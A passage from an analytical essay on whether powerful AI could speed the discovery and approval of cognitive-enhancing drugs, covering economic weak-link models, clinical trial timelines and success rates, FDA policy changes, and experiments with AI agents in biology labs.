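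The chance of at least one success is much lower if the projects share a theory. Suppose all 20 projects depend on the same theory of what limits healthy reasoning. The theory has a 20% chance of being right, and if it is right, each project has a 30% chance of success. Each project still has a 6% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now only 20%, because they all fail if the theory is wrong. Adding another 200 projects based on the same theory would make almost no difference.

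Spreading the 20 projects evenly across four unrelated theories, each just as likely to be right, would raise the chance to 52%. Having many AI researchers would therefore help most if they came up with different theories. They might not, because millions of copies of one model have learned from the same scientific literature and may share its mistakes. Amodei suggests training separate groups of copies for particular tasks, which might make their theories more varied.

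Theories of human reasoning are especially hard to test in animals, so a wrong one could go undetected until human trials. By then, all the projects that depend on it would have spent years on it.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models the same problem in more general terms. He starts with Amodei's phrase about marginal returns to intelligence and tries to measure those returns. He treats research as a set of tasks, and the model makes AI's effect depend on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the research as a whole.

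A small improvement in research machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because a growing share of spending goes to the tasks they cannot do.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call the remaining tasks "weak links" because they limit total output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible, while at one or above, unlimited output on some tasks could produce unlimited output overall. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy as a whole and find that even infinitely productive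 machines in a third of the economy would raise total output by less than a fifth.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a tenfold speed-up in drug research would take. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up some share of the cost, while the amount of other work stayed the same. If the share was 90% and the elasticity 0.3, output would rise only 2.7 times. For a tenfold rise, AI would have to take on 99.5% of the work by cost. But if the elasticity was 0.5, 90% would be enough. Whether Amodei is right could therefore depend on a modest difference in the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

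In practice, a laboratory that saved money by having AI do the thinking would spend it on the tasks AI could not do, as Benjamin Jones's model allows. It could hire more technicians and run more trials at once, so its output would rise by more than these figures. But more money cannot shorten a two-year safety study.

In other growth models reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the steps hardest to improve also limit the overall pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this assumption largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than the people building it. An optimist can reply that AI will eventually do the remaining tasks too, with robots for the physical ones. Charles Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on whether that happens. In their simulation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues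 past patterns of automation. Growth becomes explosive before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry and no essential task is permanently reserved for people.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones worries that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Nearly all of the weak links have to be fixed before growth speeds up much, but breaking a single link can do enormous damage. An AI system could be good enough at software to help someone attack the financial system long before AI had automated all the steps needed to make a new drug. People would then face some of the hardest decisions of the AI transition before cognitive enhancers were ready.

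### What nobody has measured

A lack of data may be the biggest obstacle to speeding up brain research with AI. Transformer argues that AI cannot learn from measurements nobody has made, and that this makes AlphaFold a misleading precedent. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a large, clean collection of protein structures that biologists had spent decades building. DeepMind also knew exactly what the system should produce, and scientists already had ways to check the results. Cancer researchers have no comparable collection, and neither do researchers trying to improve reasoning in healthy people.

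Old laboratory records would be of limited help. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, says that researchers have piles of data but don't know how to clean them up, or even whether they can. Computers can't yet simulate the missing observations either, because biologists have no complete set of rules for the body comparable to the equations weather forecasters have for the atmosphere. And measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so researchers see its state at only one moment.

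Amodei responds that AI would automate biology and also invent better measuring instruments. But the instruments would take time to build, and some of the work has to be done by hand. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, where a person has to make many small decisions in response to faint signals.

Enhancement is easier to study than cancer in one respect, because a memory or reasoning test takes only minutes. Researchers could therefore collect results from huge numbers of healthy volunteers, including many who already take caffeine or stimulants. They could use this data to learn who benefits from existing drugs and at what dose. The data would be much less useful for choosing which molecules to target next, because researchers can't take samples of healthy volunteers' brains to see what changed.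 I expect AI to improve the use of known stimulants faster than it helps develop entirely new kinds of enhancer.

### The dispute over trials

Trials are usually the largest part of the fixed delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. He attributes this partly to regulators' assumption that most drugs don't work and may be dangerous. As proof that very effective products can move much faster, he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks even that should have taken only about two months.

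The best-known reply is Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, quotes Amodei as predicting in an interview that trials would take one year. The transcript published by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, does not support the quotation. Patel said "suppose it takes a year" while asking about AI companies' revenue. Amodei had said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The error barely weakens Teslo's argument, because Amodei's 2024 essay does suggest that a drug could take about a year from start to finish.

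Teslo mainly argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. AI might raise the success rate from today's 10% or so, but researchers would still have to recruit participants, ship supplies, satisfy regulators and wait for results. She gives the example of osteoporosis, where drugs do unusually well in late trials but companies invest little because the trials are so long and expensive.

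She is right about the chance of success, but Amodei's argument is mostly about the size of the effect. A developer could be 95% sure that a drug would raise test scores by 0.2 SD and still need about 400 people in each group to demonstrate it. If the effect were a full SD, about 16 people in each group would be enough. A larger effect therefore shortens a trial, because recruiting 32 people takes much less time than recruiting 800.

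Teslo also distinguishes trials that confirm a drug's value from early ones that show researchers how it behaves in people. She argues that AI systems for drug development have learned mostly from cell and animal data, so they need data from early human trials before they can predict results with much confidence. The pace of those trials limits how fast the predictions can improve. This problem is especially serious for enhancers, because animals are a poor guide to human reasoning.

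If a pill raised healthy people's reasoning by one SD within an hour, Amodei would be largely right about the time needed to show that it worked. Researchers could recruit volunteers quickly, test them the same day and repeat the study elsewhere within months. Teslo's point about slow outcomes would hardly apply, because nobody would have to wait years for a fracture or a death. Fast results would probably attract investors too. Teslo cites a study of cancer research which estimated that each year cut from the time to market raised investment by 7% to 23%.

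Safety would take much longer to establish. If 16 people took the pill and none were seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as one in six. To be reasonably confident that the risk was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 users with no serious harm. They would also have to follow people for months or years to learn whether the benefit faded, whether users became dependent and what happened when they stopped. A larger benefit might persuade regulators to accept more uncertainty, though probably less than they accept for cancer drugs.

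If the pill instead worked by slowly changing connections in the brain, or by preventing decline decades later, even the benefit would take a long time to measure. Amodei's case for fast trials is therefore strongest for stimulant-like drugs with immediate effects. But these drugs also seem the least likely to produce large gains in healthy people, judging by the modest and mixed results of existing ones.

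Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, and to approve drugs on better surrogate endpoints. Teslo also wants better endpoints, but her priority is more and faster early trials. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry say trial sites there can start giving a drug about twice as fast as sites in the United States. For an enhancer, Teslo's proposal could help sooner than Amodei's because it doesn't depend on AI first learning to predict a drug's effects in the human brain.

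The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) suggests that regulators should state what uncertainty each piece of evidence they require is meant to resolve. They would accept a validated model or a smaller study where that was enough, and require a randomised human trial where it wasn't. AI might eventually establish how long an enhancer stays in the blood, and perhaps which doses would damage the liver. Human trials would still be needed to find out whether the drug makes healthy people think better and whether they are still well after taking it for several years.

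## The historical record of drug development

Amodei and Teslo disagree about how much faster trials could become, but both start from the same record of how long successful drugs took and how many others failed.

### How long successful drugs took

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) uses FDA review documents to measure how long 405 new drugs approved between 2010 and 2020 took to go from first human study to approval. The median was 8.3 years and barely changed over the decade. The fastest drug took less than three years and the slowest more than 20.

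More recent drugs have taken about as long. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, covers drugs that won their first approval anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID products. IQVIA runs clinical trials and sells data about them. The median was again about eight years, and the slowest quarter took at least 11 or 12.

IQVIA also publishes a yearly figure for the length of clinical development, which rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). It is a broader measure than the medians above, so the two are not directly comparable. Part of the rise came from recruitment, which lengthened from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Better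 management could in principle reverse both delays, with or without AI, because neither is imposed by biology.

All these timelines start at the first human trial. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the time from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, which leaves roughly four to seven years for discovery and animal tests. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a similar median of 5.1 years from first raising money to starting Phase I, based on nine companies that made biologics (drugs produced in living cells).

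| Stage | Typical length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | About 4 to 7 years | OpenAI's total, less the 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues measured |
| Phase I | Often no separate stage | Nine start-ups, most of which skipped it or merged it with Phase II |
| Start of Phase II to start of Phase III | 1.7 years | The same start-ups |
| Start of Phase III to approval | 4.2 years | The same start-ups |
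| FDA review (part of the 4.2 years) | About 10 months | OpenAI |

The stages in the table do not add up to the usual total, because they are medians from different samples and nine companies is a very small sample. But they do show that review takes up a small part of development time, since even an instant decision by the FDA would save less than a year.

The research behind a drug takes much longer than developing the drug itself. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 29 years from when research on the underlying technology got going to the first clinical trial, and 36 years to the first approval. Most of that research already exists for a new stimulant, but much of it may still lie ahead for a drug that improves reasoning by some unknown mechanism. The usual figure of 12 to 15 years for drug development would not include it.

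Brain drugs used to take longer to develop than other drugs. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (2018) compared 57 drugs for the central nervous system that won US approval between 2000 and 2017 with drugs for other conditions. The brain drugs approved in 2006–11 spent an average of 2.6 years longer in clinical development than the other drugs. Those approved in 2012–17 averaged 6.6 years, which was 0.4 years faster than the others. The reversal could be partly luck, because there were so few drugs in each period, but it is a reason not to add a fixed delay for brain drugs to a forecast.

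These durations also cover only drugs that succeeded. If a company spends four years on a drug that fails in Phase II, then starts again and succeeds in eight, it has waited 12 years, but the statistics include only the eight. For a type of drug that nobody has yet made, the failures matter at least as much as how long the successful drug takes to develop.

### How many drugs fail

The largest recent analysis is Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme is one drug tested for one use. Chancellor took the share of programmes that advanced from each stage and multiplied the shares together:

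0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 are submitted to the regulator and 67 are approved. Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works.

The overall success rate was 10.4% in the first analysis of this kind, in 2014, and it has fallen in each update since. Some of the fall is because companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak candidates there, which lowered the Phase I success rate from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Companies have also started more cancer programmes, only 4.7% of which succeed. But success rates in Phases II and III have fallen too, even though dropping weak candidates early should have raised them.

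In Chancellor's figures, 5.3% of neurology projects (below average) and 8.8% of psychiatry projects (above average) reach approval. If projects succeed or fail independently, a company would need 13 neurology projects or eight psychiatry projects for an even chance of at least one approval.

Psychiatry did much worse in an earlier edition of the same analysis, which covered 2006 to 2015. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* puts its success rate in that period at 6.2%, the lowest of any field except cancer, compared with 9.6% overall. That estimate rested on only 169 decisions to advance or stop a drug, so a few different results would have changed it noticeably. An older Tufts study, summarised in Applied Clinical Trials, found brain drugs less than half as likely to win approval as others. IQVIA, which combined neurology and psychiatry, reported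 that success rates fell from 13% to between 5% and 6% in the five years to 2022.

Cognitive enhancers belong to neither psychiatry nor neurology. An enhancer that adjusted a familiar signalling chemical, as stimulants do, would probably have odds of success closer to those in psychiatry, where many drugs work that way. One that acted on an untried target would more likely have odds similar to those in neurology, or worse.

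How researchers count also affects the result. If a company tests one drug against six diseases and it works for one of them, the success rate is one in six counted by programme but 100% counted by drug. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) compare how many drugs companies put into Phase I with how many the FDA approved, because they think multiplying phase rates introduces bias. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) worried about small samples from industry-curated databases. They used 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015, and several of their results differed significantly from earlier ones. The 6.7% figure is best read as roughly one in ten to one in fifteen.

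The failure rate for drugs entering trials stayed between about 80% and 91% from 1963 to 2017, according to *Six decades of evidence*, a follow-up to *Need for NAMs*, which gathered 25 publications on these drugs. *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported failures to biological causes rather than commercial or other ones. AI could therefore prevent many failures if it could predict how a drug behaves in people.

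The follow-up was a reply to a critic, Groenen, who suggests among other things that the failure rate is an economic equilibrium, in which companies with better tools attempt harder problems and keep failing about as often. The evidence does not establish this, as the reply says, but the idea is plausible, and Chancellor makes a similar point about companies taking on Alzheimer's disease and obesity. If it is correct, AI could greatly improve medicine without raising the success rate much. It might even help enhancement, since companies with easier wins elsewhere could risk attempting something new.

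### Why the brain is difficult

Researchers often don't know which target to choose. IQVIA notes that they understand the biology of many brain conditions less well than that of cancer or immune disease. Clinical Leader (2026) adds that psychiatric drug developers often don't establish what a drug does in the brain. If the drug then fails, they can't tell whether the target was wrong or the dose too low, so they learn little from the failure.

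Animal tests are also a weak guide to whether a drug will work in people. *From In Silico Hypothesis to Validation* cites Gribkoff and Kaczmarek, who blame many failures on animal models of brain disease that do not carry over to humans. Across medicine, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* reports that only 5% of therapies tested in animals win approval for human use. Mice are less useful for testing cognitive enhancers than for testing cancer drugs, because their reasoning does not resemble ours the way their tumours do.

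Results are also hard to measure. Depression trials rely on patients' own reports, which makes people on a placebo more likely to report feeling better, according to BioSpace's *5 Depression Trials That Failed in 2025*. Johnson & Johnson gave up on its drug aticaprant in March 2025 because it did no better than placebo.

Cognitive tests are more objective than reports of mood, but scores still vary with sleep, effort and practice. Statisticians express this as a test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Noise shrinks the effect that a trial can observe:

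observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If a drug has a true effect of 0.3 SD, researchers using a perfectly reliable test would need about 180 people in each group to detect it. With a test reliability of 0.6, the observed effect would be only 0.23 SD, and they would need about 300. A developer who enrolled only 180 per group could easily miss the effect and abandon a drug that works.

### COVID vaccines: how fast development can go

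The COVID vaccines are the best evidence that the usual timelines can be shortened. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of European approvals, found that clinical development of medicines against infections took a median of 7.3 years. The vaccines from Janssen and from BioNTech and Pfizer took eight months, about 11 times as fast.

The vaccine developers already had a target, because research on related coronaviruses had pointed to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Scientists had also been working on the vaccine technologies for decades, so the eight months were the last step of a much longer project. A developer of enhancers would have a similar head start only with a variation on existing stimulants.

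Vaccine makers also overlapped their trials, starting one before finishing the last, while governments paid for factories and doses that might have been useless. Any sufficiently rich company could do the same for an enhancer, but money and overlap don't guarantee record speed. Bristol Myers Squibb expanded manufacturing of Abecma, a cell therapy for blood cancer, while trials were still running. The therapy produced outstanding results, but Smith and colleagues report that it still took 5.1 years.

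The vaccine could be tested quickly because the virus was so widespread during the pandemic. Pfizer and BioNTech gave more than 40,000 volunteers either vaccine or placebo, and in less than four months 170 of them had fallen ill, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. A trial of a fast-acting enhancer would gather evidence even faster, because every participant would produce a useful result on the first day of testing, whereas more than 99% of the volunteers in the vaccine trial never became cases.

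In 2020, many people died with each month of delay, so regulators had strong reasons to decide on COVID-19 vaccines after a few months of safety data. They would have no such reason to hurry with an enhancer for healthy people. The vaccines are therefore a good precedent for proving quickly that an enhancer works, but not for proving that it is safe.

### Osteoporosis: when the science is good and the trials are slow

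Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women, has by contrast a good animal model but few drug candidates. Removing a rat's ovaries reproduces the bone loss that follows menopause, and the rat's response to a drug predicts a woman's unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

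Researchers testing a drug to prevent fractures have to wait for participants to break bones. Suppose 3% of untreated patients would have a fracture during a trial and the drug prevents a third of these. In a trial of 12,000 people, split equally between drug and placebo, researchers would see 120 fractures in the drug group and 180 in the placebo group. With a few hundred participants, they would see almost none. Phase III trials of these drugs therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

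AI could produce a similar situation in other fields, with drugs that very probably work but are held up because few companies want to pay for the trials. An enhancer meant to prevent mental decline would face a worse version of this problem, but a fast-acting one would avoid it.

A surrogate endpoint can shorten the wait for trial results. For osteoporosis the obvious one is bone density, which a scan can measure long before a fracture happens. According to Teslo, getting regulators to accept it took 12 years, mainly because companies held the trial data separately and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. Surrogate endpoints also attract investment. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending.

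Cognitive enhancement has no agreed surrogate endpoint for better thinking in everyday life. If regulators required one and it took as long to establish as bone density did, work begun in 2027 would finish in 2039. AI could speed up the analysis, but companies would still have to share their data and regulators would still have to accept the surrogate. A developer would do better to persuade the FDA that a higher score on a good reasoning test is a benefit in itself.

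### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious US attempt to speed up drug reviews has already stalled. Under then-commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA started awarding national priority vouchers, which promised selected drugs a decision within one to two months. Brown and colleagues give the usual targets as ten months, or six for a drug with priority status. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers awarded, none of them since Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, describes the program as quietly shelved, though the health department says it is continuing.

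Even at full speed, a voucher would have saved at most nine months, less than a tenth of the usual time in trials and review. That speed also depended on the reviewers' capacity. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported from an industry conference. After many staff left in 2025, the agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

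Makary also wanted the FDA to ask for fewer pivotal trials, the large studies that provide the main evidence for approval. The agency has traditionally expected two, but early in 2026 he announced in a medical journal that one would normally be enough. It is unclear whether this will last, because by July the regulatory news service RAPS was reporting a retreat from policies he had announced in journals (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

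Dropping the second trial would save a lot of money but less time than expected, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. Regulators had already approved some drugs on the basis of one trial. Argenx ran a single pivotal trial of Vyvgart, for a rare disease that weakens the muscles, and won approval 6.2 years after starting Phase I.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, starting with antibody drugs. An enhancer would more likely be an ordinary pill, so it would benefit later, if at all. Companies also run many of the longest animal studies during human trials, so skipping those studies would not bring the first human dose sooner.

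Australia's notification system, which spares most early trials a regulator's review, is older and helps early in the process. Teslo's estimate of how much faster trial sites can start there comes from informal interviews, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It also covers only the start of early trials, which is a small part of total development time. But that part could matter most to volunteers who want to try an enhancer before approval.

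Figures for total development time cannot yet show any of these changes, because a typical drug approved in 2026 entered trials around 2018. For older programmes, Brown and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, was associated with 3.0 fewer years of clinical development, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 4.5. Breakthrough status, which gives a promising drug more attention from the agency, was associated with 1.3 fewer years. The programmes themselves probably saved less time than this, because the drugs may have been better to begin with.

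Both programmes are for serious conditions, so a drug to enhance healthy people would not qualify. There is no established route for approving such a drug, and so no standard for what a trial should measure, how large a gain is worthwhile or how much risk is acceptable. The first developer would have to settle these questions with the FDA. It would be easier to seek approval for a disorder such as ADHD and let healthy people use the drug off-label. The past figures for psychiatry would then apply fairly well.

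### How far the past applies to much better AI

The long-run trend in drug development gives reason to doubt that better tools will bring faster cures. According to OpenAI's paper, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold and one method of making large numbers of candidate molecules improved 800-fold. Scientists in 1950 who knew these tools were coming would surely have expected the number of new drugs per dollar to rise.

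However, the trend measures cost and is weak evidence of how many years a drug takes. The earlier tools also sped up only particular steps, such as reading genes or making molecules, and people still had to work out which target mattered. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would do that too. No past period included anything like it, so the record cannot rule out a much higher success rate. An early hint of one is that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I (IQVIA, 2026), although later phases resolve most of the doubt about a drug's benefit.

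Some parts of the historical record are better guides to the future than others. The time a side effect takes to appear depends on the human body, so past experience should remain a good guide. Recruitment and the gaps between trials depend on organisation, and could shrink quickly if companies made this a priority. The FDA has cut its average review from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, which shows that such delays can shrink. But trials grew longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–13 to 89.8 in 2014–18. Success rates are the hardest to extrapolate, because they depend on how well researchers can predict a drug's effects, which AI might change.

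For a forecast that assumes excellent AI, the fastest drugs of the past are a better comparison than the median ones. Osimertinib, for lung cancer, went from its first human trial to accelerated approval in 984 days, but that approval relied on a surrogate endpoint, which an enhancer would lack. Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, is more encouraging because it took 1,043 days, a little under three years, without accelerated approval.

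Elexacaftor was Vertex's fourth approved drug for cystic fibrosis, and each of the earlier ones had spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development. By then the company knew how to run the trials and what the FDA wanted to see. A new stimulant could benefit in the same way from decades of experience with methylphenidate and modafinil. Developers of the first drug to improve reasoning by a new mechanism would have no earlier drugs to learn from, so their position would be closer to Vertex's when it developed its first cystic fibrosis drug.

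## Experiments with AI in biology and neuroscience

Researchers would have to find a new mechanism for improving reasoning before anyone could test a drug that uses it. AI could help by analysing data faster, or by making discoveries that people would otherwise have made much later. But most discoveries about the brain don't lead to an enhancer. To develop one, researchers have to find a drug target and show that acting on it makes healthy people think better. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI on several kinds of biological work, mostly on steps that come well before these.

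### Predicting the results of brain experiments

If AI could predict the results of experiments, neuroscientists could skip the unpromising ones. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this ability called BrainBench. Each question pairs the summary of a paper published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with a version that neuroscientists rewrote to have a different result but the same background and methods. For example, they might change an increase to a decrease or swap the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real summary, so guessing would score 50%.

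Language models averaged 81.4% accuracy on 200 of these pairs, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item raised human accuracy to just 66.2%. The models did better in all five branches of neuroscience that the test covered.

The researchers didn't ask the models which summary was real. They calculated how surprising each model found the two texts, using a measure called perplexity:

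perplexity = exp(−average log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each word, or part of a word, based on the text before it. The researchers counted the text with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and treated the choice as confident when the two perplexities were far apart. Confident choices were right more often, which could help a laboratory decide how far to trust a prediction.

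Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had scored well by remembering the papers. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items, and it beat the experts. Accuracy fell sharply when they gave the models only the sentences containing the results, so the models must have been using the background and methods too.

It is less clear what the models had learned. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text that ran backwards also did very well on BrainBench. The models seem to pick up statistical patterns in the literature without reading it as a person would. That may be enough for choosing experiments, but a drug developer also needs to know why a result occurs, because the explanation suggests what to target. Luo and colleagues expect human experts to keep supplying explanations.

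The two-way choice also makes the task easier than most decisions in drug discovery. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a model can judge each candidate on its own with 81.4% accuracy, which is harder than choosing between two. It would select about 200 candidates, of which 16 would work. Experts with 63.4% accuracy would select about 370, of which 13 would work. Using the model instead of the experts would cut laboratory tests almost in half and find about three more working drugs, but more than 90% of the candidates it selected would still fail.

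BrainBench may also favour unsurprising results. Luo and colleagues point out that a result a model predicts confidently might be only a small advance, while one that contradicts its prediction could be a breakthrough. A new way to improve reasoning in healthy people would probably be a surprise, since decades of neuroscience have not produced one. Newer models may predict much better than the old ones in the study, but they would still have learned from a literature with few examples of successful enhancement.

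### AI agents in the laboratory

Other researchers have let AI choose experiments and learn from the results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, was used to improve molecular cloning. In molecular cloning, biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations on the joining step, and scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and gave the model the results. They ran five rounds, with 44 reactions in all, and separately tried 13 of the model's ideas for getting the DNA into the bacteria.

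The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the standard commercial method from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change: spinning the bacteria down and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA, which raised efficiency 36-fold on its own. The more inventive change, adding two proteins that help matching strands of DNA pair up, raised efficiency only 2.6-fold. OpenAI believes nobody had used the two proteins together in a laboratory method before. It doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

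People did nearly all the physical work. In a separate trial, a robot carried out one of the improved methods and achieved a relative gain of 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold that human scientists achieved, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies.

OpenAI's second test relied much more on robots. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and software checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and GPT-5 interpreted the results.

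The GPT-5-driven lab cut the cost of making the protein by 40% from the previous best result. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 per gram, implying a previous cost of about $700. The mixture also yielded 27% more protein, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The project took six months, but GPT-5 needed two months and three rounds to beat the record once it had the relevant papers, a web browser and a computer for analysing data. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. OpenAI has shown the gain for only one protein, a fluorescent one that laboratories often use for testing.

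Neither test shows how much time AI saves, because OpenAI compared the results with an existing method and an earlier record. To measure a speed-up, it would have to give a team of biologists the same equipment and number of experiments, and see how long they took to match the AI's results. Ordinary optimisation software would be another useful comparison in the Ginkgo test, since earlier researchers had already used machine learning to make these mixtures cheaper. Both companies also stand to gain from good results, since OpenAI sells the model and Ginkgo sells time in its laboratory.

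Both tasks suited AI unusually well because a round of cloning took a day or two, protein yields were available the same day, and a single number was enough to tell whether a change had worked. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed short strands of DNA that bind to a target molecule, over several rounds of laboratory tests. The team chose this task partly because the tests were fast enough to repeat. The paper also identifies laboratory work as the main bottleneck now that AI systems for biology are spreading. An experiment on whether a drug helps old mice learn would give AI far fewer chances in a year to correct its mistakes.

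### An AI-proposed drug for an eye disease

The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse gave Robin, its system of AI agents, a task much closer to drug discovery, which was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin formed hypotheses, planned experiments, interpreted the data and suggested what to do next, while people carried out the experiments (FutureHouse, 2025). *Nature* published the work a year later (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*).

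Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and chose drugs that might do this. One of them, ripasudil, was already in clinical use for another purpose. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that ripasudil and an experimental compound called KL001 both worked in cells in the laboratory. Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. The results pointed to the gene *ABCA1* as a possible target for other drugs.

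Robin's work is the best evidence so far that AI could find an enhancer among existing drugs, since it found a new use for a drug that doctors already prescribe. Robin did more than speed up analysis, but FutureHouse had no human team working on the same problem for comparison, so the time saved is unknown. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers think the idea would have been very hard to reach without their agents, while some people on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. The makers also say that it is not yet a bold leap by AI, and that the drug needs further validation before anyone can consider it a viable treatment.

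Google's AI co-scientist also proposes hypotheses for laboratories to test. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes agents that write laboratory procedures, turn them into instructions for machines and revise them after real tests. It finds that existing agents still fall short of what fully autonomous laboratory work would require. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that AI can complete parts of the research cycle with particular equipment, but that no one has shown it can work unattended as a general scientist.

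*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an AI agent can follow a sound procedure, obtain a real measurement and then attach an explanation that the data don't support. If mice learned a maze faster on a potential cognitive enhancer, for example, an agent might conclude that the compound improved memory when it had only made the mice less anxious or hungrier for the reward. Chemists could then spend years designing drugs for the wrong target.

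### Maps and models of the brain

Some of AI's clearest benefits for neuroscience have come from mapping how neurons connect. Researchers slice brain tissue very thinly and photograph it with an electron microscope. AI then traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The MICrONS project, which included the Allen Institute, followed in 2025 with a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

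Tracing these neurons entirely by hand would have taken so long that probably nobody would have tried. AI therefore made a new kind of research possible, as well as speeding up existing work. But a human brain is about a million times the size of the mouse sample, and a wiring map doesn't show which connections limit a person's reasoning or how a drug might improve them.

The MICrONS researchers also recorded neurons in mice that were watching videos, and trained an AI model to predict the activity. The model could predict how the neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not seen in training. With a good model, neuroscientists can test thousands of images on a computer and use animals only for the most informative ones, which could save a lot of time in vision research. Such a model would help less with enhancers, because drug developers need to predict responses to chemicals rather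 than images. Training a similar model of human reasoning would require recordings of many individual neurons in people as they think, and these are rare because they involve surgery.

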